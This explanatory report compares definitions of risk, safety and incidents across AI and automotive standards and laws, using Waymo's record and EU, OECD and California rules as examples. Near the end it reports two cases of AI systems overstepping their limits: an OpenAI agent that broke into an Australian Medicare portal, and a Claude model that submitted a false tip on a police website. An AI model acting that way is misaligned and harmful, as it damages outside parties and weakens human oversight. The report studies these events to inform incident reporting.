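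The brief and the presentation are not independent evidence, because Josep Soler Garrido of the JRC is the brief's first-named author and gave part of the presentation. Both are right about the definitions. Their criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is slightly too harsh, because the standard has clauses on individuals, but those clauses don't prevent the retailer's managers from accepting the discrimination.

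JTC 21 followed the Commission's line. prEN 18228 uses Guide 51's definition of risk, and ISO 31000 gets one page in an informative annex.

The other meaning is still present in European standards. In February 2024, CEN and CENELEC published ISO/IEC 23894, which uses organisational risk, unchanged as EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024. A catalogue lists a draft European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, prEN ISO/IEC 42001. A software company that advertises that it follows "the European standard on AI risk management" could truthfully mean EN ISO/IEC 23894, so a customer would have to check the standard's number to know which meaning applies. According to ETUC, JTC 21 is preparing a technical report on how the standards for the AI Act fit together, which would be a good place to warn readers about the two meanings.

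### What certified companies would have to redo

Some providers of high-risk AI systems already have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so they will need to do more. The table compares the parts that differ most, using the May 2026 text of prEN 18228 and Article 9.

| Part of the work | ISO/IEC 42001 | prEN 18228 and Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
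| Meaning of risk | the company may choose | harm-based |
| What the company assesses | its AI systems, singly or in groups | each AI system, throughout its life |
| Acceptable risk | criteria that the company sets | objective criteria for each remaining risk and for the total |
| Reducing risk | the company picks controls and justifies any it leaves out | better design first, then protective measures, then information and training |
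| Testing | no main clause of its own | a test plan, with measures and thresholds set beforehand |

The change in the meaning of risk probably causes the most work, because it affects every entry in the risk register. A company that chose Guide 51's definition has less left to do, though it may still need to add interference with rights.

Much of the rest can stay, because rules on staff competence, document control, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action don't depend on what risk means. CEN-CENELEC's quality management draft, prEN 18286, has similar chapters. The impact assessment is also valuable because it should already identify the people the system affects.

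The retailer could turn its impact assessment into the kind of chain that prEN 18228 requires:

- hazard: the model treats a gap in employment as a sign of a weak candidate
- risk scenario: recruiters rely on the tool and don't read the applications it rejects
- hazardous situation: a woman applies after two years at home with a child
- harm: she loses her chance of an interview because of the gap.

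The retailer would then have to estimate how often this happens, test the tool for it, and consider a better design before relying on a warning to recruiters. It has until December 2027 to do so because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The lawsuit does not belong in this file, but the finance department will still want to know about it. The retailer could keep both entries in one database if it followed TR 5469 and labelled each with its field. Without those labels, someone will eventually sort the "risk" column by size and rank the €5,000 entry last, even though the two entries use "risk" in different senses.

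## What it takes to be called safe

Once a company has estimated its risks, somebody has to decide whether they are low enough. Nobody can build a car that will never hurt anyone, so safety standards don't require zero risk. Under these standards, a product is safe if the remaining risk is "tolerable", "acceptable" or not "unreasonable". The result depends heavily on who makes that judgment.

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm from the use of AI. Engineers can try to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, but Habli treats acceptability as a social judgement that depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return.

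| Standard | What counts as safe | Whose view matters on paper | Who usually decides before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | freedom from risk that is not tolerable | society's | the manufacturer or plant operator, sometimes within a regulator's limits |
| ISO 26262 (2018) and ISO 21448 (2022) | absence of unreasonable risk | society's | the manufacturer |
| UL 4600 (2023) | acceptable remaining risk, as the safety case defines it | the safety case author's | the developer |
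| prEN 18228 (May 2026) | remaining risk that meets the provider's criteria | the provider's | the provider |

"Tolerable" and "unreasonable" are nearly opposites. Under IEC 61508, a risk is tolerable if people accept it in its context, given society's current values. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to "valid societal moral concepts". Neither standard has a procedure for finding out what society thinks, so in practice the company's engineers and managers make the judgement.

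Regulators sometimes narrow that judgement. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. Koopman and Widen warn that ALARP can be too lax for a new technology, because there may be no practicable way to make the technology's risk acceptable. A fixed upper limit like the British one deals with this, since a risk above the limit is intolerable even if nobody knows how to reduce it.

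American car regulation has no such number. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, list what the authorities consider instead, including the product's usefulness, the severity and likelihood of harm, and whether a safer design was available. The regulator usually applies these criteria only after a car is on the road, when it decides whether to pursue a recall.

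### Letting the developer set the bar

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this robotaxi has acceptable risk on the streets of Phoenix". The developer divides it into smaller claims, such as "the car detects pedestrians at night", and supports each with evidence, such as test results. Habli values this format because it exposes reasoning that engineers would otherwise leave unstated. An outsider can ask whether the tests included people in dark clothes, or how confident the developer is in the result.

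Under UL 4600, the document that argues a system is safe also sets the safety target, so an assessor can reject a poor argument more easily than a low target. The American military standard MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further measures. Like UL 4600, it sets no level of acceptable risk, but it makes clear who is responsible for the decision.

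Under prEN 18228, the provider sets its own acceptable levels of risk but must consider the "state of the art", which CEN-CENELEC defines by generally accepted good practice, not the latest research. A provider whose competitors all test for discrimination would therefore find it hard to justify not testing. But this requirement does little if the whole industry has low standards.

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or privacy intrusions. Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time, but so far JTC 21 has passed the task on to providers. Teichmann also compares the Act's treatment of high-risk systems with ALARP, under which a company can stop reducing risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.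 That reading is generous to providers, since Article 9's limit is technical feasibility, not cost.

### Two hundred small risks

Judging hazards one at a time can make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose a robotaxi has 200 independent hazards, and its engineers limit each one to one harmful event per 100 million hours of driving. The rates add up, so the car could cause a harmful event every 500,000 hours on average.

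If the car averages 30 mph and every event kills one person, each hazard causes one death per 3 billion miles. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles, so each hazard on its own looks about 40 times as safe as ordinary driving. All 200 together cause one death per 15 million miles, about five times the ordinary rate.

Setting a limit for each hazard also rewards companies for listing more hazards. If a company splits "brakes for no reason" into ten hazards, one for each kind of weather and road, it gets ten times the allowance for the same fault.

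Of the vehicle standards, only UL 4600 directly calls for adding up the item's risks, and it "highly recommends" this rather than strictly requiring it. Koopman and Widen find that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require manufacturers to calculate the net risk of the whole vehicle or consider how unrelated hazards combine, although some may do so. ISO 21448 uses the same definitions of risk and safety, but a manufacturer that validates its car with a long endurance run will count every hazard that shows up, including any that nobody had listed.

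IEC 61508 assigns integrity levels to safety functions individually, so the total risk depends on how the engineers derived each target. prEN 18228 has separate clauses on criteria for the overall remaining risk and on evaluating it. The provider therefore has to consider all the remaining risks together at least once, though not necessarily by adding them up, since a burn and a breach of privacy have no common unit.

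Even a correct sum covers only the hazards somebody has found, which is a serious limitation if dangerous surprises are heavy-tailed. It also doesn't show whether the events are spread out or come all at once. At the rate above, a fleet that drives 50 million hours a year would have 100 events on average, or about two a week if they are independent. But every car in the fleet may run the same software, and Koopman and Widen worry about a bad update, a power cut that turns off traffic lights, or an overloaded phone network. Any of these could cause dozens of crashes in one afternoon, which would be much harder for hospitals to cope with than two a week.

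### Safer than a human driver

The best-known test for a whole vehicle is positive risk balance, which means that the car does less harm than human drivers would. A German government ethics commission made the idea influential in 2017. It concluded that authorities shouldn't license automated driving unless it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, and that if so, the technically unavoidable risks can be acceptable. Koopman and Widen report that the German car industry in particular has used positive risk balance as a guide since then.

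Positive risk balance solves the problem of the 200 hazards, because a count of all crashes includes every cause. It is also easy to explain to the public. The difficulty is choosing which human drivers to compare against. The American average includes drunk drivers, snow, and cars about 12 years old, so a new robotaxi on quiet streets in fair weather should easily do better. Road type also matters. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type had about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter benchmark, a "careful and competent" human driver.

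A car can also crash less often than average even when its self-driving software makes it less safe. In an invented example, older cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and new cars with automatic emergency braking have 70. A company adds self-driving software to the new cars, and crashes rise to 90. It can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than the average car, even though its software added 20. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite an analysis by Goodall (2023) in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, even though their cars were much safer than the national fleet.

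Researchers disagree on how much safer than human drivers self-driving cars have to be. In an influential RAND report, Kalra and Groves (2017) argued for deploying cars that are only 10% safer, because more people would die while waiting for better ones. Liu, Yang and Xu found that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would require cars a hundred times as safe.

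### Waymo's record and California's ban

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 crashes avoided. They also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

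Waymo has a stake in these figures, but its method is careful. It uses crash reports that federal rules require, publishes a list so that others can repeat the analysis, and adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

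An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), supports the general picture. Over roughly 50 million miles, the crash rate per million miles was 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Some of the advantage may come from driving newer cars, but a risk subsidy could hardly explain the 96% drop in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. On city streets, Waymo almost certainly passes the positive risk balance test for injuries.

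California nevertheless banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. The incidents began in May, when Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company paused its freeway rides, filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incursions, and later resumed the rides. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

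KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing the cars' repeated entry into areas where construction workers were present. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that Waymo stressed there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101.

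Both sides can be right, because the 82% figure provides very little information about these events. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. Its comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it does not count three cars driving into a work zone without hitting anyone.

Even injuries to road workers would barely change the average. Waymo's rate implies about 182 injury crashes over the whole distance, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers. If robotaxis had driven into work zones 20 times and injured a worker one time in ten, Waymo's total would have been 184, still 82% lower than the human total. But a one-in-ten chance of injury each time a robotaxi drives in would be appalling for the people repairing the road.

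The DMV also knew that the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May incidents hadn't worked, because three cars later made a similar mistake on the same day. The repeated mistake is evidence about what the next car will do at the next closure, which an average over 271 million miles can't provide. Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which fairly describes how rare they are per mile but not their cause.

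If Waymo's cars are as good on the freeway as in the city, the ban will still lead to more injuries overall, because some passengers will now make freeway trips with human drivers. Waymo's published comparison has no freeway benchmark, so it can't settle this. In any case, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, rather than a better average.

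Although judging hazards one at a time can miss a total risk that is too high, as with the 200 hazards, it can also catch a bad behaviour in a system whose total risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen note that American regulators mostly judge hazards this way. For example, Tesla had to recall cars that rolled through stop signs, and would have had to do so even if their overall crash rate was good.

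### Safety as a list of constraints

Koopman and Widen would make this a matter of definition. In their other 2024 paper, on redefining safety, they stop treating safety as a single quantity of risk that engineers have to make small enough. A system instead has to satisfy a list of constraints, and a low total risk is usually just one of them. Three definitions do most of the work:

- **Loss** is an adverse outcome of any kind. Besides injury, damage to property and harm to animals or the environment, it includes damage to the system itself and "negative societal externalities", which are costs that fall on outsiders.
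- **Risk** combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with how important the consequences are to stakeholders.
- **A safety constraint** is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system.

The definition of loss includes obstructing fire crews, even if no one proves an injury. Under a note to the definition, a loss counts regardless of who is to blame. If robotaxis brake so oddly that other cars hit them twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, all of those crashes count as losses, even if the police always blame the other driver.

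Under the usual definition of risk, ten broken legs are the same risk whoever breaks them. The new definition includes the "pattern of losses", so ten broken legs among children getting off school buses can be a greater risk than ten spread across a city, because people care about who is hurt and where. A severe enough consequence can also outweigh a low probability.

A list of safety constraints can include the older tests, such as a limit on the risk from each hazard, a limit on the total risk, and a requirement of positive risk balance. It might also include rules not directly tied to a risk estimate, such as a requirement to stop fully at stop signs or a limit on the risk to one group of people.

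The limits on who bears the risk address cases like this one, adapted from Koopman and Widen with invented numbers. Human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. Robotaxis replace them, and the yearly total falls to 50, but 40 of the dead are pedestrians. The overall risk balance is strongly positive, yet twice as many pedestrians die, and they may never have ridden in a robotaxi. A constraint that no group may become worse off would rule these cars out.

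A system is "acceptable" under this scheme if a safety case shows that it meets all its constraints. Koopman and Widen want engineers to avoid calling anything simply "safe". They also require the safety case to make a "sound" argument, where UL 4600 uses the word "valid". In logic, a sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true, so a developer who reasons perfectly from a wrong map would not have a proper safety case.

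### Objections to the constraints

One objection is that the duties have no limit. Koopman and Widen mention that robotaxis could increase deaths by drawing passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. If this counts as a negative societal externality, a robotaxi company would have to treat its fares as a safety matter, and it's hard to see how an engineer would test whether a fare is safe.

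They accept that vehicle designers can't assess every such effect before release, so they turn outside effects into rules about behaviour where possible. For example, a rule could require a car to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine approaches with its siren on, even if the car's software detects no risk of a collision. Another could require it to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. Engineers can test whether a car follows both rules, which answers much of the objection.

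The definition refers to stakeholders' requirements but doesn't settle who lists them or how to choose among them. A fire department is clearly a stakeholder, but arguably so is a taxi drivers' union that wants no robotaxis at all. If the developer chooses, it is as free to set a low bar as it is under UL 4600. Habli would involve the people affected or representatives they trust, such as regulators. That seems more promising, but it needs a regulator willing to do the work.

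Constraints can also conflict. When a robotaxi is waiting at a red light with a fire engine behind it, one rule requires it to make way and another forbids it to cross the line. If a car must meet every constraint to be acceptable, no car can be acceptable. The solution for rules like these is to write exceptions, as traffic law does.

Limits for groups are harder to set. Suppose robotaxis are exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, such as cyclists, children and road workers. An assessor tests each group separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one group wrongly appears worse off is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A rule that no group may be worse off therefore needs a margin for error, and someone has to decide how large it should be.

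The most serious objection to constraints is that they can increase total deaths. In the pedestrian example, a redesigned robotaxi might meet the constraint by keeping pedestrian deaths at 20 a year, but save fewer people in cars, so that 60 of them die. Compared with the original design, 20 fewer pedestrians die but 50 more passengers and drivers do, which raises total deaths from 50 to 80 a year.

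Koopman and Widen concede that avoiding such transfers of risk may limit the technology's benefits, but they give legal and practical reasons for avoiding them anyway. A driver who has saved many lives can't use that record to excuse a negligent killing, and they see no reason to give a computer's manufacturer that excuse. They also expect the public to reject cars that kill people in ways a competent driver wouldn't, whatever the statistics. There is a moral reason too, since the pedestrians bear a risk for other people's convenience.

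These reasons justify some constraints better than others. If the company could protect pedestrians with a few months of work on its software, requiring that work is easy to defend, because the delay would cause very few deaths. A permanent ban on a car that would save 50 lives a year is much harder to defend. The definitions don't distinguish between the two cases. A safety case could at least record how many deaths each constraint is likely to cause, so that whoever imposes it has to look at the number.

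### Would new words change anything?

A company could get most of the same results without new definitions. "Unreasonable risk" already refers to society's moral concepts, and most people would probably call it unreasonable to double pedestrian deaths. Koopman and Widen reject this solution because companies have an incentive to interpret loose terms in whatever way costs them least. They add that a standard's meaning should be explicit in its text and not depend on outside guidance that nobody has to follow.

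The argument about "unreasonable" is convincing, but it also applies to the proposed vocabulary. "Importance to stakeholders" and "negative societal externalities" are looser terms than "physical injury". A company that interprets "unreasonable" in the least demanding way could decide that road workers aren't very important stakeholders, or give almost no weight to the obstruction of fire crews. The new definitions would work best if the standard included a minimum list of constraints, so that an auditor could point to a missing one.

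None of the standards compared here has adopted the proposal. IEC 61508 (2010), ISO 26262 (2018), ISO 21448 (2022) and the 2023 edition of UL 4600 all predate it. prEN 18228 came two years after the proposal, but CEN-CENELEC still defines risk in it by the probability and severity of harm. Koopman and Widen presented their definitions as the start of a discussion and suggested trying them in UL 4600. They thought ISO 26262 could keep narrower terms as long as a design team that used the wider ones could still conform.

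Lawmakers already use constraints of this kind without the new vocabulary. The EU's AI Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, and a provider can't get around the ban by showing that its system does more good than harm.

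## Which events count as incidents

Engineers find some hazards by analysis and learn of others from accidents, complaints and close calls. The definition of "incident" determines which of these events are recorded. Three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of a California freeway without hitting anyone. A record limited to injuries would have omitted this, and engineers at another company who consulted it about construction zones would not have learned of the event.

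*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Its working definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. The OECD, the EU and California have each defined some kind of incident, for different purposes.

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

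The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, needed definitions for a common reporting framework and for its AI Incidents Monitor, a database built from news reports. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws.

| Term | Meaning, in outline |
|---|---|
| AI incident | the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of certain legal obligations; or harm to property, communities or the environment |
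| serious AI incident | the same, but with death or serious harm, a serious violation, or a serious and irreversible disruption |
| AI disaster | a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope |
| AI hazard | an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |

The first definition is very broad because the word "use" covers harm from a system that works as its designers planned. The notes broaden it further by including intentional misuse and by counting financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property.

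The OECD's definition of a hazard covers near misses as well as elements of a system's design, training and operating context. In Guide 51, a hazard is a source of harm, whereas a near miss is an event that has already happened. Suppose a driving system was trained on too few pictures of people in yellow, and it brakes late for construction workers six times without hitting them. An analyst using the OECD's definition could record one hazard (the gap in the training data), six (the near misses) or seven (both).

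### The AI Act's serious incident

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authorities. They have 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if somebody died, and 2 if it disrupted critical infrastructure. EU AI Act's annotated *Article 73* lists a start date of 2 August 2026. But the main duties for high-risk systems now begin later, so authorities will probably receive few reports before December 2027.

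The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets each phrase. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) reports that the Commission took comments until 7 November 2025 and planned to issue a final version afterwards, so the draft reflects the Commission's thinking but is not a settled interpretation.

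The Act doesn't define "incident" on its own. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the technical documentation states. It advises against drawing a strict line between the two. Its examples include misclassifications, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. The pedestrian detector's failure to detect a man in a carnival costume would therefore count as an incident, even though the detector met its target of 99%.

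Planned behaviour is harder to classify as an incident. The packing-line system that injures workers' wrists, for example, hasn't deviated from its planned behaviour, so a provider could argue that no incident occurred, however many workers needed surgery. The OECD's wording doesn't allow that argument. The argument might well fail under the draft too, because the draft treats a recruitment system that excludes women as reportable, and such a system may be reproducing its training data faithfully.

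The phrase "directly or indirectly" includes harm that occurs through a human decision, such as when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan. The draft's test is whether the harm would have happened without the incident. When this is uncertain, the draft refers to both what is "reasonably likely" and what is "more probable", which can lead to very different results.

Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls places 100 heart patients too low, so their ambulances arrive late. Fifty of them would have died even with prompt ambulances, but 70 die with the delay. The system has caused 20 deaths, but nobody can tell which 20. The chance that the delay caused any given death is 20/70, or about 29%. A provider that has to report a death only when the system more likely than not caused it would report none of them. It would report all 70 if the rule required only a reasonably likely link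 and a 29% chance met that standard.

### The four outcomes

Death or serious harm to health is the clearest outcome. In the draft, serious harm includes a hospital stay, a chronic disease, or a psychological disease that prevents someone from functioning day to day.

To count as an incident, a disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include lost patient records that nobody can reconstruct and a power substation that takes years to replace. A week-long blackout that ended when engineers reconnected the supply would probably not qualify, unless it met the health condition by killing or seriously injuring someone.

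Serious harm to property or the environment also counts. The draft's criteria for property damage include whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose, and a minimum damage of 5% of the purchase price. They also include cultural value and people's livelihoods.

The remaining outcome is the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. Unlike the other three, it doesn't contain the word "serious". The draft adds a limit by interpretation, under which only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale" should be reportable.

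### Harm that nobody has to report

The draft standards count any interference with a fundamental right as harm, so a provider can fill its risk file with harms that never become serious incidents. A serious incident can also be missing from the risk file, because JTC 21 removed property damage from the definition of harm in prEN 18228.

| Event | Harm under prEN 18228 (May 2026) | Serious incident, on the draft guidance's reading |
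|---|---|---|
| A bank's software lawfully scans customers' payments for fraud | yes | no, because nobody has infringed an obligation |
| A hospital employee uses an AI search tool to read one patient's file without permission | yes | no, because the scale is small |
| A recruitment program excludes women | yes | yes |
| A sorting robot burns down an empty warehouse | arguably not | yes |

The recruitment case is less certain than it appears in the table. The retailer's tool marks down applicants for gaps in employment but doesn't exclude women as such. A practice that mostly disadvantages women can be lawful under EU law if the employer can justify it objectively. The retailer could therefore record 1,000 harmed applicants in its risk file and still deny any infringement until a court ruled against it. Its lawyers put the chance of a claim at 1%, so a court will probably never rule on the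 matter, and without a ruling the company would never accept that the 15 days had begun.

The condition about scale has a similar weakness. Suppose 200 small employers use the same program, and it wrongly rejects five women at each of them. Only the provider could see all 1,000 cases. The Act requires employers to tell the provider about any serious incident they identify, but an employer that sees five doubtful rejections has no large-scale infringement to report.

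The Commission can reasonably argue that without a filter, authorities would receive reports that require no action from them, and that a risk file has a different purpose from a report to the authorities. But the first objective in the same draft is an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns, and the system can't give early warning if harm has to reach a large scale before anyone reports it.

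### California's critical safety incident

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it made California the first state with a law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Their developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The law as enacted recognises four kinds:

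- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

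A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways. The list doesn't include discrimination or ordinary accidents.

Only the entry on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". For example, if a criminal group stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty under this definition to tell the state until someone was hurt. A report would help the authorities most before then, while they might still stop the thieves from using the model.

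### A false tip and a breached portal

Two events from the summer of 2026 test these definitions. In the first, Anthropic had assigned its AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

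Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such behaviour into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". In the introduction, it calls them "behaviors" and "cases", and uses "incidents" for more severe cybersecurity events it had disclosed earlier. The Philadelphia police responded that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

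The second event began on 19 June, when OpenAI was running an internal agent without the safeguards its public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into another body's portal, the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or other personal information.

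| Definition | False police tip | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | only if the cost of dealing with it counts | probably, because of the cost of dealing with it |
| OECD, serious AI incident | no | no |
| OECD, AI hazard | probably | yes |
| AI Act, serious incident | no | no |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | no | no |

The OECD's definition of an ordinary "incident" is the hardest to apply. Its notes include financial harm and set no minimum amount. Services Australia's security analysts worked through the night to investigate the breach, which costs money, and the Philadelphia police had to search their records, which costs a little. On this reading both events are incidents, but the false tip became one only because Anthropic disclosed it. Without the disclosure, the police would have spent nothing and the tip would have been only a hazard.

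Whether the tip was a hazard depends on how one treats the spam filter. If a detective had received the tip, she might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person. An analyst who assumes the filter always works could call that outcome implausible. Safety engineers usually count the event as a near miss anyway, because a similar form on another website might have no filter.

Neither event produced any of the AI Act's four outcomes. Both took place outside the EU, and neither involved a high-risk system on the EU market. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but the Commission's draft guidance doesn't cover that duty.

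SB 53 covers neither event, though it comes close to both. The tip was false, but it might have deceived the police, not Anthropic. The law lists cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight among the routes to catastrophe, but the Medicare breach caused nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

A definition from computer security fits the breach much better. The EU's NIS 2 Directive on cybersecurity, which the Commission's draft quotes in a footnote, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The agent compromised confidentiality by reading non-public files. The directive doesn't apply to an Australian agency, but it shows that an incident can be defined without requiring harm to people.

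### What the authorities objected to

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, the email would have been two weeks late. It went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

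In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response, and described the event as "a new kind of cyber incident". *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

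The authorities reacted strongly to an event that neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would class as reportable. They objected mainly to an AI system gaining access without permission, and to hearing about it late. None of the harm-based definitions includes lack of permission as a criterion. A legislator who shares the Australian government's concern could make unauthorised access by an AI agent reportable in itself, just as NHTSA can demand a recall for a dangerous behaviour before it has hurt anyone.

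### How definitions change a count

The AI Incident Database, which anyone can search and submit reports to, counts "near harm" as well as harm as an incident. The OECD classes a near miss as a hazard instead, so incident totals based on the two definitions aren't comparable. The definitions differ even though two researchers who helped develop the database also took part in drafting the OECD's, according to the Digital Safety Research Institute, where both worked.

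The same two researchers, Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth, wrote *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) with Khoa Lam about the effect of such rules. Submissions that failed the database's test for an incident had piled up in its review queue, although many contained useful information about possible harm. The three proposed a second category, "issues", for risks that hadn't yet led to an event. They also proposed "variants" for repeated incidents involving the same system and kind of harm, so that one faulty program wouldn't fill the database.

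Both rules can greatly change a total. The retailer's wrongful rejections count as 1,000 incidents if each applicant is a separate incident, or as one incident with 999 variants if they are grouped. San Francisco's fire department listed 74 cases of interference by robotaxis. A database that required proof of injury or damage might admit only the few collisions among them, whereas one that accepted near misses could admit almost all 74. A journalist who compared the two databases could mistake this difference in admission rules for a large change in robotaxi safety.

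### The case for each kind of definition

Workload is the most practical argument for a narrow definition. Suppose a dangerous behaviour causes harm one time in 50, and an authority receives 200 reports of harm a year. If each report takes an official a day, one person could handle them all in roughly a working year. If the authority also asked for every near miss, it would receive 10,000 reports and need about 45 officials. With fewer officials, it would have to skim the reports and might miss the ones that mattered.

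Narrow definitions also make comparisons between companies fairer. Deaths are hard to overlook, while near misses are mostly found when someone looks for them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A competitor that reviewed nothing would have had a cleaner record, so regulators who ranked companies by near misses would penalize the ones that searched hardest.

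The argument for a wide definition is that it reveals problems earlier. If a behaviour has a 2% chance of causing harm each time and has occurred 20 times, the chance that it has not yet harmed anyone is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A record limited to harm would probably be empty, while one that included near misses would have 20 entries, enough for an engineer to look for a common cause. The difference is larger for rare and very severe harms, because under a definition like California's there may be nothing to record until the first catastrophe.

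Near misses also let developers learn before anyone is harmed. Although nobody was arrested over the Philadelphia tip, the developer of any agent that fills in forms can learn from it to check what its own agent does on a police website.

Aviation has separate reporting systems for serious events and smaller ones. Airlines and pilots must promptly notify investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have also been able to report smaller mistakes and close calls confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. Analysts can look for patterns in these reports without using the number of reports to rank airlines.

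An AI version of confidential reporting for pilots would need one added rule, requiring a company to tell the owner of any system its agent had entered. A pilot's close call often has no outside victim who needs to hear about it, but Services Australia could fix the weakness in the Medicare portal only once it knew. A confidential report might have warned other developers about their agents while the portal stayed open.

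## Who chooses the definitions, and the case for sharing them

Two committees write most AI glossaries. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, dates from 2017 and published its vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. Its members are national standards bodies, and each participating country has one vote. JTC 21, the European committee, dates from June 2021.

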